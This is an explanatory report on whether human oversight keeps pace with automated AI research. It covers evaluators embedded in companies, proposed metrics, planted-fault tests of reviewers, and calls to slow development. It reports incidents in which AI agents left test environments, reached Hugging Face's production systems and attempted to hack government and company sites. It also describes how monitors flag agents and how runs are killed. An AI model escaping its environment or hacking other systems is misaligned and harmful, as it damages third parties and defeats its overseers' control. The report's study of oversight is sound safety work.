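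Companies have over a decade to improve on today's methods of oversight if Erdil is right, but they may have to rely on something close to those methods if the AI Futures Project is right. Whether people will lose control depends on how quickly oversight improves, as well as on how much time there is.

### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report from December 2026. Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of incidents in 2026, including attempts to hack government websites and other firms, that involved all the leading AI companies. They call these incidents the first real cases of bounded loss of control.

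In the case that attracted the most attention, OpenAI lost control over where its agents acted, and they reached Hugging Face's production systems during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an investigation, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

In another incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged the agents' behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI regained control 2.5 hours after that by simply killing the run, so the agents could have continued for up to about 2 hours and 48 minutes. Killing a run works only while the agents depend on computers that the company can reach, so agents that had copied themselves elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

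Overload doesn't seem to have caused either incident. At Hugging Face, the monitors that could have given an early warning weren't running. In the other case, somebody looked at the flag almost immediately, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. Busy staff may be more likely to leave a monitor off or take hours to stop a run, but that is speculation. Chan and colleagues note that a company with the capacity for oversight may not use it, which explains the Hugging Face case better than a shortage of reviewers does.

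A serious incident could still produce more flags than people could review promptly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000. At 50 transcripts a week, roughly the number that people at Anthropic read, reviewing them would take 100 weeks. In an emergency the company could assign more people, or stop all the agents before reading the transcripts, much as a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading.

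### Publishing measurements

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap depends on more than the amount of unchecked work, because higher stakes also call for more oversight. They think automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. But automation could also widen it by producing more experiments to check and leaving fewer people with hands-on knowledge of the systems.

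To find out which is happening, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. These include how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how many defects escape review. They don't think any one metric is reliable, but it would be a strong warning if, for example, AI's part in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work rose together.

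Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving large training runs. Companies would then plant flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for approval, and report what share of the planted proposals people reject. Such tests are badly needed. Apollo has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

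One objection is that companies choose what to report, so outsiders can't easily compare them. Anthropic rates how much of its work AI leads, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers measures such as agent use, lines of code and numbers of experiments. A common standard would help, but published figures can also become targets. People read 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag, or 0.05%. If the company made its monitors less sensitive and they flagged only 1,000, the share would rise to 5% without anyone reading more. The share of planted faults that people catch is harder to raise without better checking, provided that outsiders plant the faults.

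Companies may also object that detailed figures would help their competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive figures only to auditors or governments. This protects the company, but the public has to trust whoever sees them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

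METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic said in its August report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

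The main weakness is that the public can't check the evaluators' reasoning. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing it, even though the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on the result.

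The company also influences what evaluators examine. Pistillo and colleagues report that the assessment was meant to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but this check was dropped partway through. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the example supports it.

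Even a well-informed evaluator may have little power if the company can change the standard. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary, predicts that if a model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold. Some such changes would be sensible, because a badly drawn threshold can stop harmless work. But the company would be deciding whether its own model was harmless, so an outside body should have to approve the change.

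### Slowing development to match oversight

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at publication, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), and 1,386 by mid-September. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown. His reasons included the breach at Hugging Face and the start of recursive self-improvement across the industry.

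Pacing has the advantage of limiting output as well as raising review capacity. For example, companies could agree to add research agents only while their monitors and reviewers together caught at least 90% of planted faults. A company that wanted to speed up its research would then have a reason to invest in better checking.

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic declined to commit to stopping by itself because this would do little except change who leads. Anthropic would want several leading companies in different countries to stop together, under terms that others could verify. This position is convenient for a company that would rather continue, but the argument is sound if its rivals are close behind and less careful.

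Verification is also difficult. Anthropic describes computing power as one of the easiest parts of AI research to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). An inspector could perhaps establish how many chips a company was using, but that wouldn't show whether anyone understood the results. METR's inspection didn't extend to checking how much computing power went to safety.

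A slowdown also helps only if companies use the time well. Chan and colleagues warn that when automation frees researchers' time, they may spend it on making models more capable instead of on oversight. The same could happen during a slowdown that limited only the size of training runs.

Lifland and colleagues go further than pacing and would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so using one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If Erdil's later date is right, an immediate pause could delay useful work for years before the danger arrived. A limit tied to how many planted faults companies catch would delay much less work in that case, because it would slow companies only when they caught too few.
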